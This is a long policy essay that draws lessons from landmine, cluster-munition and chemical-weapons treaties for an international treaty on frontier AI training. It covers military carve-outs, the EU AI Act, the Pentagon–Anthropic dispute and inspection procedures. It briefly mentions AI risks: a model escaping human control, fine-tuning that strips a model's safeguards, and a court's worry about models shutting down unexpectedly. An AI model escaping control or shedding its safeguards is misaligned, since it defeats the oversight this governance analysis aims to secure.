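Most large-scale use by governments was by states outside the treaty. Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines every year since the survey began in 1999, and Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party to the treaty. Clinton put the toll at more than 25,000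 a year in 1997, but that was an estimate, while the recent figures count recorded cases, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the decline.

Many of the states that joined were probably the ones that needed mines least, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Still, destroying 55 million usable weapons was a real change in behavior. The treaty required fairly large changes from many of its members, though the largest would have been in countries that stayed out.

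Some of those countries changed their behavior too. In 2024, 173 states voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, more than the treaty has members, and only Russia voted against it. The United States banned exports in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not cause that ban. But for decades afterward the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for mine clearance than any other country, according to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

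### American policy since 1997

American presidents have moved toward the treaty and away from it several times.

| Year | Administration | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Clinton | Sets targets to end use outside Korea by 2003 and have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006 |
| 1998 | Clinton | Promises to join by 2006 if the military finds suitable alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops the aim of joining and keeps self-destructing mines |
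| 2014 | Obama | Ends production and limits use to Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Lifts the geographic limit on use |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Orders a new policy without geographic limits |

The other governments could not have counted on American membership even if they had agreed to everything the United States requested in Oslo. The nine-year delay it requested would have ended around 2006, which was also Clinton's target date for Korea. American plans still relied on mines there after that date. If the conference had granted the delay, the United States might have joined, but it would then have had to ask for more time, withdraw or break the treaty. Joining would also have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A report from the U.S. Congress in 1997 or 1998 noted many committee members' strong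 views on the treaty and described the exceptions that the United States had failed to win as critical.

### Weapons outside the cluster munitions ban

Norway led the negotiations on cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Like the landmine treaty, it forbids use, production, stockpiling and transfer "under any circumstances". China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. But the cluster munitions negotiators were more willing than the landmine negotiators to accommodate particular weapons and alliances.

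One accommodation is in the definition. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a weapon from the ban if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not hit a target;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

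The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that use sensors to search for armored vehicles. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors, but the treaty bans it because it releases 40 small warheads. Britain had hoped to keep the M85, a small submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, but gave it up during the negotiations. Many submunitions of the same type had failed to explode when Israel used them in Lebanon in 2006, despite good results in tests.

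The exclusion protected weapons that some of the negotiating states owned, as the American proposal on mixed mines would have done. Unlike that proposal, it set conditions that address the reasons for the ban. A weapon with few submunitions, each aimed at one vehicle, covers a smaller area and leaves fewer explosives behind. An inspector can also count and weigh submunitions, while the word "near" would have let each army decide how far apart its mines could lie. Critics reply that sensors and self-destruct mechanisms may perform worse in combat than in trials, as the M85 did. That is a good reason to check performance in the field, but the low limit on numbers still reduces the harm if the electronics fail.

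### Joint operations under Article 21

The other accommodation concerns alliances. NATO members expected to keep fighting alongside the United States, which might use cluster munitions. Both treaties forbid a party to assist anyone in a banned activity, so an officer who planned supplies or refueled aircraft for a joint operation might break the law. Several governments addressed this problem under the landmine treaty through their own declarations, and in Dublin they obtained a clause addressing it in the cluster munitions treaty itself.

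Article 21(3) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows parties to take part in military operations with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids. Under paragraph 4, a party still may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use where the choice of weapon is "within its exclusive control". The article also requires each party to encourage non-members to join, tell them about its obligations and make its best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons.

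Supporters argue that without the clause, close American allies such as Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan might have stayed out and kept their own stockpiles. The clause gives soldiers on joint missions a clear defense, and it applies the same rule to every party, unlike separate national declarations. It also legally requires allies to argue against cluster munitions from inside a coalition, where they may have some influence.

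Opponents of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which allows members to join military operations with non-members, say that it weakens the treaty's ban on assistance because paragraph 4 does not list assistance among the acts that remain forbidden. Human rights groups argue that members may join an operation but may not help with a banned strike, though the text is not explicit on this point. Canada read the exemption more broadly in its 2014 law, which lets Canadian personnel in joint operations direct or authorize activities that may involve a non-member's forces using cluster munitions. Paragraph 4 also forbids a member to expressly request cluster munitions only when the choice of munitions is within its "exclusive control", so a commander who shares that choice with an ally can arguably ask for them.

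The clause probably helped bring in American allies, and the treaty benefited when they destroyed their stockpiles. But the drafters could have achieved this with narrower wording. A sentence that protected routine participation but forbade knowingly assisting a particular strike would have met the allied armies' main need.

### Withdrawals and a claimed suspension

Neither treaty lost a member until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed how its neighbors judged their security. Lithuania was the first to leave the cluster munitions treaty, giving notice in September 2024 with effect from March 2025. The treaty's exclusion for advanced weapons did not help a government that wanted cheap munitions to use against large formations, and Article 21 covered only what its allies might do.

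In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. They said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April.

| State | Notice of withdrawal | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
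| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

The military case for withdrawal was less settled than the ministers implied. Latvia's armed forces had concluded in January 2024 that the country should not withdraw, and their commander said more modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was currently no need to withdraw. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since indicated they will produce mines, which suggests they wanted more than a political signal.

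The landmine treaty had 166 parties before the exits. It now has 162, including Lebanon, which has since joined, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

Ukraine could not use the same route, because a withdrawal would not have taken effect until its war ended. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Parliament had approved the suspension with 299 votes, and it will last until Russia's armed aggression has fully ceased, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Parliament Approves Suspension of Ottawa Treaty*. Russia is not a party and was already using mines on a large scale. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) describes the decision as an attempt to restore reciprocity, but one that is problematic under treaty law.

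Ukraine invoked the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that it had joined the landmine treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had removed that basis for joining.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that the landmine treaty was plainly meant to bind countries under attack, because it applies "under any circumstances", forbids reservations and blocks withdrawal during a war. Ukraine knew this when it joined, so a war is hard to describe as an unforeseen change. The paper also argues that, because of Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances does not apply in armed conflict.

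The last reply is slightly overstated. Under Article 73, the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, so other rules of international law govern them. Those rules don't help Ukraine much either. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed that a state defending itself may suspend treaties that are incompatible with its self-defense, but the Commission's commentary excludes treaties designed to apply in war.

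Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among the parties that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The law is therefore fairly clear, but the parties had no means of enforcing it. The 2026 edition of the landmine survey found that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines.

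### Would an exemption have kept these states in?

A right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, like the one rejected in Oslo, would have let Ukraine use them lawfully. It would have helped the other five countries less, because an army that plans to lay mines on the first day of a war has to make, store and practice with them in peacetime. The exemption would therefore also have had to cover production and stockpiles. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat and wanted the freedom to prepare. An exemption that broad would have removed most of the treaty's effect on the countries using it.

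Even with the exemption, the five states would have had to report on mines, clear them and not export them. They would also have had to justify using the exemption each year to governments that had given up mines completely.

However, the exemption would have been available to every party since 1999. Many of the 94 states that destroyed their stockpiles have hostile neighbors or have fought wars, and some would probably have kept mines in reserve. The treaty might have avoided the five withdrawals in its twenty-seventh year, but its parties would probably have destroyed far fewer mines in the first ten years. Nobody can test this, but governments seldom destroy weapons that the law allows them to keep.

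The ban on wartime withdrawal may have unintentionally given governments that fear an invasion a reason to leave early, since they must complete their exit before the fighting starts. None of the five has given this as its main reason, but the timing of their decisions is consistent with it.

### Applying the comparison to frontier AI

A landmine ban brings local benefits even when major powers stay out. If Mozambique clears a field and stops laying mines, its farmers are safer whatever the United States does in Korea. Frontier AI development is much more concentrated, with American and Chinese developers training most of the leading models. A strict treaty without either country would resemble the case in which members account for 10 percent of the activity. It might also push developers to move training runs to non-members, a problem that hardly arises with mines.

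The United States or China could therefore demand more in AI negotiations than the United States could in Oslo, and other governments would have a stronger reason to agree. Those governments would still need to examine the terms, because a treaty that exempted most large training runs to secure American and Chinese membership would lose its effect.

Stigma is also less likely to restrain countries outside an AI treaty. Campaigners could show photographs of children injured by mines, and many generals thought they could do without the weapons. Frontier models have far greater military value, and the worst harms a treaty would aim to prevent have not happened.

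The drafting lessons carry over better. Suppose that in negotiations on the hypothetical treaty on training runs, the defense ministry's government asks for exemptions like those sought in Oslo. An exception for runs that support forces guarding an armistice line would cover the run of about 5×10^25 FLOP, and other governments with hostile borders would ask for the same. A nine-year delay would leave time for 32 consecutive runs of 100 days. In Oslo, a delay would have let an army keep a familiar weapon somewhat longer, but nine years of AI development would produce models the negotiators could not have anticipated.

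An exclusion modeled on Article 2(2)(c) would be safer. It could exempt a military model only if the model did a single task, such as recognizing vehicles in radar images, could not write text or computer code, and stayed below a fixed amount of computation. Inspectors could check these conditions without asking what the ministry intended. The exclusion would cover many ordinary military systems but not the ministry's general-purpose model.

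Allies of a non-member would probably ask for their own version of Article 21. Suppose the ministry's country stays out of the treaty and rents the 15,000 chips from a company in an allied country that has joined. A clause permitting "military cooperation" might let the ally supply the building, power and engineers for a run that it could not lawfully hide if the run were its own. The drafters could permit joint operations and shared intelligence but require each party to report, test and open to inspection any large run on its territory, whoever the customer is.

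## Exempting military use or exempting military development

The cluster munitions treaty exempts some weapons by describing their physical features, down to the weight of each submunition. Negotiators can't describe a military general-purpose model this way, because it may be identical to a civilian one. To spare defense work, they have to decide which stage of a model's life to exempt. A use-based carve-out exempts military or intelligence uses of a model but leaves its development covered. A development-based carve-out exempts building a model when the builder or the purpose is military or intelligence-related.

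A single training run can produce a model that hospitals, armies and spy agencies all use. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list military systems including Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from the Chinese armed forces. Both are based on Llama, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download.

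A use-based carve-out would exempt what the two armies did with Meta's models, and a development-based one would exempt the extra training that adapted the models for military work. Neither would exempt Meta's own training runs, which had no military purpose.

If a law regulates only how AI is used, exempting military use exempts the armed forces from the whole law. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, which include the EU but not the United States or China, prohibitions concern what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

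### The word "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption can cover any type of organization, including a private contractor or an army.

The word "exclusively" keeps products sold for both military and other uses inside the Act, so a company that sells the same face-recognition system to an army and a police force must comply. The words "in so far" keep the army's own use of the system outside the Act, even though the seller has to meet the rules for its police customers.

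Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with systems that change hands or purposes:

- If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies.
- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the company must comply.
- If an army takes over a civilian system, with or without modifying it, the army's use is outside the Act.

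The first rule can be hard to follow. If an army lends a system to a civilian agency that handles benefit claims, the agency may need records of how the developer built and tested the system, and the army may have classified them.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", which combined both kinds of carve-out. Later that year, according to ECNL (2022), a draft from the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council justified the exclusion on the ground that public international law was the more appropriate framework for military AI. The final article extends the exclusion to defense and national security, but shifts it toward use by no longer mentioning development.

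### A model sold to both markets

The AI Act distinguishes an AI system, the product that people use, from the model inside it. INNOQ's *Article 2* presents Article 2(1) as covering companies that put AI systems on the EU market and, separately, companies that put general-purpose models there. Article 2(3) excludes only AI systems.

Suppose a company trains a model with 4×10^25 FLOP and sells it to European hospitals and a European army. Under the EU AI Act, the company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Selling to the army removes none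 of these duties, although the Act does not cover the targeting software that the army builds on the model.

The duty to report incidents would probably work less well when the customer is a military. If the model fails inside a classified system, the military may not tell the company, which then could not report the failure.

The rule is less clear when a company sells a general-purpose model only to a defense ministry. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exempt the company, because its military exclusion mentions systems and not models. But the same paragraph preserves the member states' powers over national security. A government would argue that supervising its ministry's supplier interferes with those powers, and a court could reasonably agree.

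The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models start when someone puts a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it to itself never does this. The Act therefore comes close to exempting development by government laboratories, even though Article 2(3) does not mention development.

### When national security takes an activity outside EU law

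The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments have argued that this puts anything they do for national security beyond EU law, but the EU's Court of Justice has read the provision more narrowly.

In *Privacy International* (2020), Britain argued that EU law did not cover its intelligence agencies' bulk collection of communications data because the purpose was national security. The Court held that this purpose alone does not exempt a government from EU law. EU privacy rules applied because Britain had ordered telecom companies to hand over the data. If the agencies had collected it themselves, without imposing duties on the companies, those rules would not have applied.

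On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court applied this reasoning to French and Belgian laws that required companies to store such data. It held that a government may still order general storage for a limited time, subject to independent review, if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, the Court held that EU limits on working time can cover soldiers' ordinary service but not military operations or operational training.

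These rulings depend on the activity and on who must carry it out. By analogy, a company that trains a model for an intelligence agency could remain subject to EU law, as the telecom companies did. Article 2(3) removes that possibility for AI systems because it applies to every type of entity.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, argues that the exception goes against the earlier case law. That claim is somewhat too strong, because the Court decided how far existing EU rules reached, and legislators may choose to give a new law a narrower scope. But the essay argues persuasively that the exception may matter less than it appears to, because other laws still apply and the line between national security and public security is hard to draw. For example, the Act probably covers police who scan faces at a stadium after a bomb threat, but probably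 not the intelligence service if it scans the same faces for the same reason.

### The purpose test for chemicals

The 1993 chemical weapons treaty regulates chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and it does not exempt defense ministries. Article II defines toxic chemicals as weapons unless a party intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, domestic riot control and military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. For example, an army may burn a toxic rocket fuel but may not spray it on enemy soldiers.

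The same chemical can therefore be lawful in one place and a weapon in another. A city may store chlorine to clean its water, but chlorine that an army loads into bombs is a chemical weapon. Nitrogen mustard is both a blister agent and a cancer drug. Hospitals need only small amounts of it, so a ministry that kept several tons would struggle to justify them as medical research. The treaty also limits each country to one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals, including nitrogen mustard, whatever the permitted purpose.

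The quantity of a chemical is useful evidence of its purpose because weapons usually require far more of it than medicine or research does. The amount of computation does not distinguish military from civilian AI in the same way. Training data might be better evidence, since a ministry that claimed to be building a logistics model would have to explain a large collection of virus research. Checking this would require access to the data, which governments guard more closely than the amount of computation they use.

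A purpose test also depends on what the developer intends, so it suits a treaty against deliberate misuse, such as training a model to design pathogens. It is much less effective against a model that escapes human control, because a ministry can build one by accident while pursuing a lawful purpose.

### A draft treaty with no military exemption

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoid the question of intent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft limits training as an activity, whoever does it and for whatever reason:

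- A developer may carry out a run of up to 10^22 FLOP without reporting it.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government must report the run in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only listed techniques.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans the run.
- For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

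If a developer breaks these limits without authorization, the draft presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. A purpose test would require other governments to establish what the developer intended.

None of the draft's fifteen articles exempts military work, but a technical body may authorize safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, including supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A defense ministry could apply to build a narrow, single-task system. However, the United States and China could each veto the other's request, whereas a self-judging exception would let each government decide for itself.

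The draft also requires access to secret data. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the government must give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data, with logs and protection against copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. The commentary lists classified data among the sensitive material these safeguards are meant to protect, so a government must show data even if it is classified. If the staff do not get enough access, they may refuse the run.

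To accommodate governments, the technical body may rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive sites and allow foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but think some verification is necessary even for them. They also recognize that other governments may see different rules for different sites as unfair.

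The United States and China could each still protect a secret program. Inspecting a suspected undeclared site requires consensus in the executive council, and they are its initial members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Continuous monitoring of declared data centers does not depend on this vote, but a government hiding a military run would not declare the data center it was using.

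### Commercial models in military service

In 2026 the United States government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, argued in court over who decides how the military may use a commercial AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government said it could accept no restrictions. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes the Pentagon's demand as "every lawful use", and many accounts use the phrase "all lawful purposes".

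The talks failed, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company challenged both designations. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can stop buying Claude but cannot punish the company in its other business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case.

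The appeals court majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The dissenting judge thought the law applied to suppliers that might sabotage a product, not to a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

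OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon at the end of February to run its models on classified networks. The agreement allowed the models to be used for any lawful purpose, but OpenAI said that existing law, its own safety systems and the involvement of its security-cleared staff would prevent their use in mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to the department's chief technology officer.

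The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about the use of finished models, not about whether anyone should know the size of Anthropic's training runs or test the resulting models. A treaty carve-out for military use would therefore have given the Pentagon most of what it publicly demanded. It would not have settled everything, because developers can build limits on use into a model during training. If a treaty required them to train models to refuse certain tasks, a government could object that this development rule restricted military use.

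Constantin notes that a European company in Anthropic's position would have to rely on its contract, since the AI Act does not cover exclusively military systems. That is right about the army's use of the model, but if the company also sold the model to civilians, it would still have to meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

### The US memorandum on commercial models

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, directs defense and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI as a general policy. They may customize a commercial product or develop their own where security or the mission makes commercial products unsuitable. The memorandum also gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that their staff can use models as advanced as those available to the public.

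Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a mission-critical AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but may grant waivers of up to a year.

This policy is hard to reconcile with the Paris Call, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies promised to be able to shut down the models they control. The two are compatible if control passes to the government when the military starts using a copy, but then the promise no longer covers that copy. A treaty that let an international body order a company to withdraw a dangerous model would have the same problem, because American contracts may have removed the company's power to do so.

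The memorandum gives negotiators some reason to prefer a carve-out for military use. As long as agencies mostly adapt commercial models, a treaty that covers commercial training also covers the most expensive stage of building military AI. That could change, because the memorandum also calls for a plan to give agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities, which an agency could use to train its own models.

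### Four cases

The hypothetical treaty on training runs above 10^25 FLOP could exempt military and intelligence use, or it could exempt training by or for the armed forces and intelligence services. The table compares both versions with the EU's AI Act.

| Case | Use-based carve-out | Development-based carve-out | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency fine-tunes a civilian model on secret data | Company's run covered; fine-tuning usually below the threshold; agency's use exempt | Company's run covered; fine-tuning exempt at any size | Company's model duties apply; agency's use is outside |
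| Ministry trains a model and later releases it | Training covered from the start | Training exempt; duties on release only if the treaty adds them | Applies once civilian use or sale begins |
| Company's internal model serves only an agency | Training covered; agency's use exempt | Exempt if the run was for the agency | Unclear for the model; agency's use is outside |
| Ministry's classified run | Training covered; later military use exempt | Exempt | Outside |

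**Fine-tuning on secret data.** Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Suppose a company trains a civilian model with 4×10^25 FLOP, and an intelligence agency fine-tunes it on intercepted messages with 5×10^22 FLOP. The company's run exceeds the treaty's threshold, but the agency's run is only 1/200 of the threshold, so the choice of carve-out makes almost no difference.

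Both versions have the same weakness here, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little computation. The drafters could add the two runs together and treat any fine-tuning of a large model as notifiable, but then thousands of ordinary businesses that fine-tune models would have to report too. The draft by Scher and colleagues would catch the agency's run on its own, since that run is above 10^22 FLOP. But the agency would then have to show its intercepts to international staff and get approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and an intelligence service is very unlikely to agree to that.

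A ministry might train a model and later release it to civilians. Under a use-based carve-out, it would have reported the training run and admitted inspectors before it knew that it would release the model. Under a development-based carve-out, civilians could receive a powerful model that no outsider had examined. A rule like the one in recital 24 would help by applying the treaty when the model's purpose changes. The model could still be tested then, but nobody could inspect a training run that had finished a year earlier. The treaty would also have to require the ministry to keep records from the start, in case it released the model.

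Suppose a company trains a model, decides not to sell it, and gives only one intelligence agency access. Under a use-based carve-out, the company must still meet every obligation that applies to training. Under a development-based carve-out, its obligations depend on when the agency became involved. The training run is exempt if the agency ordered the model in advance. But if the agency asked for access after seeing the finished model, the run was an ordinary commercial one, and the company should already have given notice of it.

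A company that wanted to avoid inspectors would therefore have good reason to sign a small defense contract before each large training run. Drafters could limit the exemption to models that the government pays for, owns and keeps from other customers. This would stop the simplest evasion, but a government that wanted to use the same advanced models as the public could not claim the exemption for them.

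A carve-out for military development exempts the defense ministry's classified training run of about 5×10^25 FLOP from notification, testing and inspection. Under a carve-out for military use, the ministry must give notice and admit inspectors, but its lawyers could argue that a duty to test a model "before use" regulates military use, which is exempt. The drafters could avoid this argument by requiring the test at the end of training, whether or not anyone plans to use the model.

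Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the ministry could not lawfully complete the run. Its 15,000 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 28 minutes and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, in less than two days. The full run would use fifty times that much computation.

### The case for each carve-out

Exempting only military use keeps the treaty's duties in force during training, when a model acquires its capabilities. It also lets governments keep their missions secret, because other parties would learn that a run had taken place and roughly how large it was, but not whether the model was later used to plan an air campaign or translate intercepts. Nobody would have to classify a run as civilian or military before the developer knew who the customers would be.

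The main drawback of exempting military use is that a dangerous model can do harm even when nobody is training it. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, rules have to cover its operation as well as its training. An army could, for example, run thousands of copies on a classified network and have them look for cheaper ways to train the next model. The carve-out would exempt that work as military use. Scher and colleagues also consider it much harder to verify what a model is doing than whether someone is training a new one, so removing the carve-out might add a duty that nobody could check. A better answer is to exempt military use only for models that have passed the treaty's tests, which would still exempt most systems but not the most dangerous ones.

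Supporters of a development-based carve-out can argue that the existence and size of a military program are themselves secret, and that some governments will not join a treaty that reveals them. They can add that the exemption has little effect while agencies rely on commercial models, because the treaty still covers the training of those models. Armed forces also have reasons to avoid unreliable systems. The American memorandum, for example, requires testing and calls for AI that its users can control.

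The exemption would change who builds the models. A company facing an inspection could look for a military customer, and a government that wanted to avoid oversight could move training from companies to its own data centers. Other governments would learn nothing from internal testing, however careful. An upper limit on exempt computation would reduce this risk. A treaty with a 10^25 FLOP threshold could, for instance, let defense ministries train in secret up to 2×10^25 FLOP and apply all its duties above that. The ministry in the example would reach this limit on about the 39th day of its run, so it would have to give notice of the run in advance or train a smaller model.

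## Covering classified AI programs without full disclosure

A defense ministry may accept that it must report a large training run but still want to keep everything else about the program secret. Other governments need to know only whether the ministry followed the treaty's rules. An ideal inspection would reveal only that, but real inspections always reveal more. Someone who walks through a data center to count chips also sees where the guards stand, how the cooling works and perhaps a map on a screen. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a deal fails when this extra information is too useful to a rival, so the practical task is to reveal less while still verifying compliance.

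Some government secrets concern a program's content, such as what the model can do, what data it learned from and which missions it serves. Inspectors can often work around these, because the government can cover a screen or close a door. A program's existence is harder to protect, because the government must disclose a building before anyone can inspect it. A government could reduce this problem by declaring all its large data centers, civilian and military, in a single list. Other parties would then know where the chips were but not which building housed the secret program.

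### How a challenge inspection works

The 1993 chemical weapons treaty has detailed rules for inspecting places that a government would prefer to keep closed. A party can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, whether or not the other has declared the site. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, whereas the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues requires consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which is Part X of its Verification Annex, sets out the procedure:

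1. The requesting state gives the location of the site and explains its suspicion. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
2. The inspectors and the inspected state settle the perimeter. The requested line must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. The inspected state can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's line applies.
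3. The inspected state records the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors take over this task when they arrive. They may also take air and soil samples just outside the perimeter.
4. The inspected state must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.
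6. The inspectors report only facts related to the treaty, and assess how much access they received. The inspected state may ask them to leave confidential details out of the version that other governments see.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, meaning the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see and do. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing whether particular substances are present, which comes close to the ideal of a yes-or-no answer. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

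In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. Under managed access, inspectors are still entitled to an answer, though the government can influence how they get it, whereas a self-judging security exception can release a government from answering at all.

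The inspected state can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random. Suppose a data center has 20 halls and the inspectors choose five. If a violation occupies one hall, they have a 25 percent chance of entering it. If it occupies ten halls, they have a more than 98 percent chance of entering at least one. Random selection is therefore better at detecting large training runs, which need thousands of chips, than small violations.

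The timetable would work less well for AI. Up to five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Chemicals may leave traces in soil and pipes that are hard to remove in that time, but a computation leaves little except records. An AI treaty would therefore need to have meters or other recording equipment installed before anyone became suspicious.

### A procedure that nobody has used

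The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no party had used this procedure by July 2025. That was still true in June 2026, when *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) surveyed possible checks for an AI treaty.

Governments have preferred less confrontational methods. The OPCW, the treaty's inspection body, has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and other countries to deal with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. Parties can also ask one another for clarification under Article IX. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom made such a request in March 2026. Russia responded eight days later, and France wrote again in May.

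Challenge inspections may be absent because the threat of one deters cheating, or because the procedure is too hostile to use. A government that requests an inspection publicly accuses a rival, and helps to clear that rival if the inspectors find nothing. Many governments do not seem to expect an inspection soon. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. An American law lets the president refuse an inspection on security grounds.

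Managed access under Part X has never been used to search a secret military site at a rival's request, which would be its hardest test. An AI treaty could make inspections routine, so that a visit would not imply an accusation, and reserve challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

### Nuclear inspections and the American exclusion

Routine inspections can miss weapons programs outside declared facilities, as Iraq's case showed in 1991. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) describes how Iraq spent about a billion dollars on a secret nuclear weapons program while international inspectors monitored only its declared facilities. The program might have escaped detection if Iraq had not lost the Gulf War and been forced to accept far more intrusive searches. Experts then advised the IAEA to borrow from Part X, including its rules on managed access.

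In 1997 the IAEA adopted a Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety requirements or keep information about weapons from spreading. The article does not list national security in general as a reason. Managed access must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

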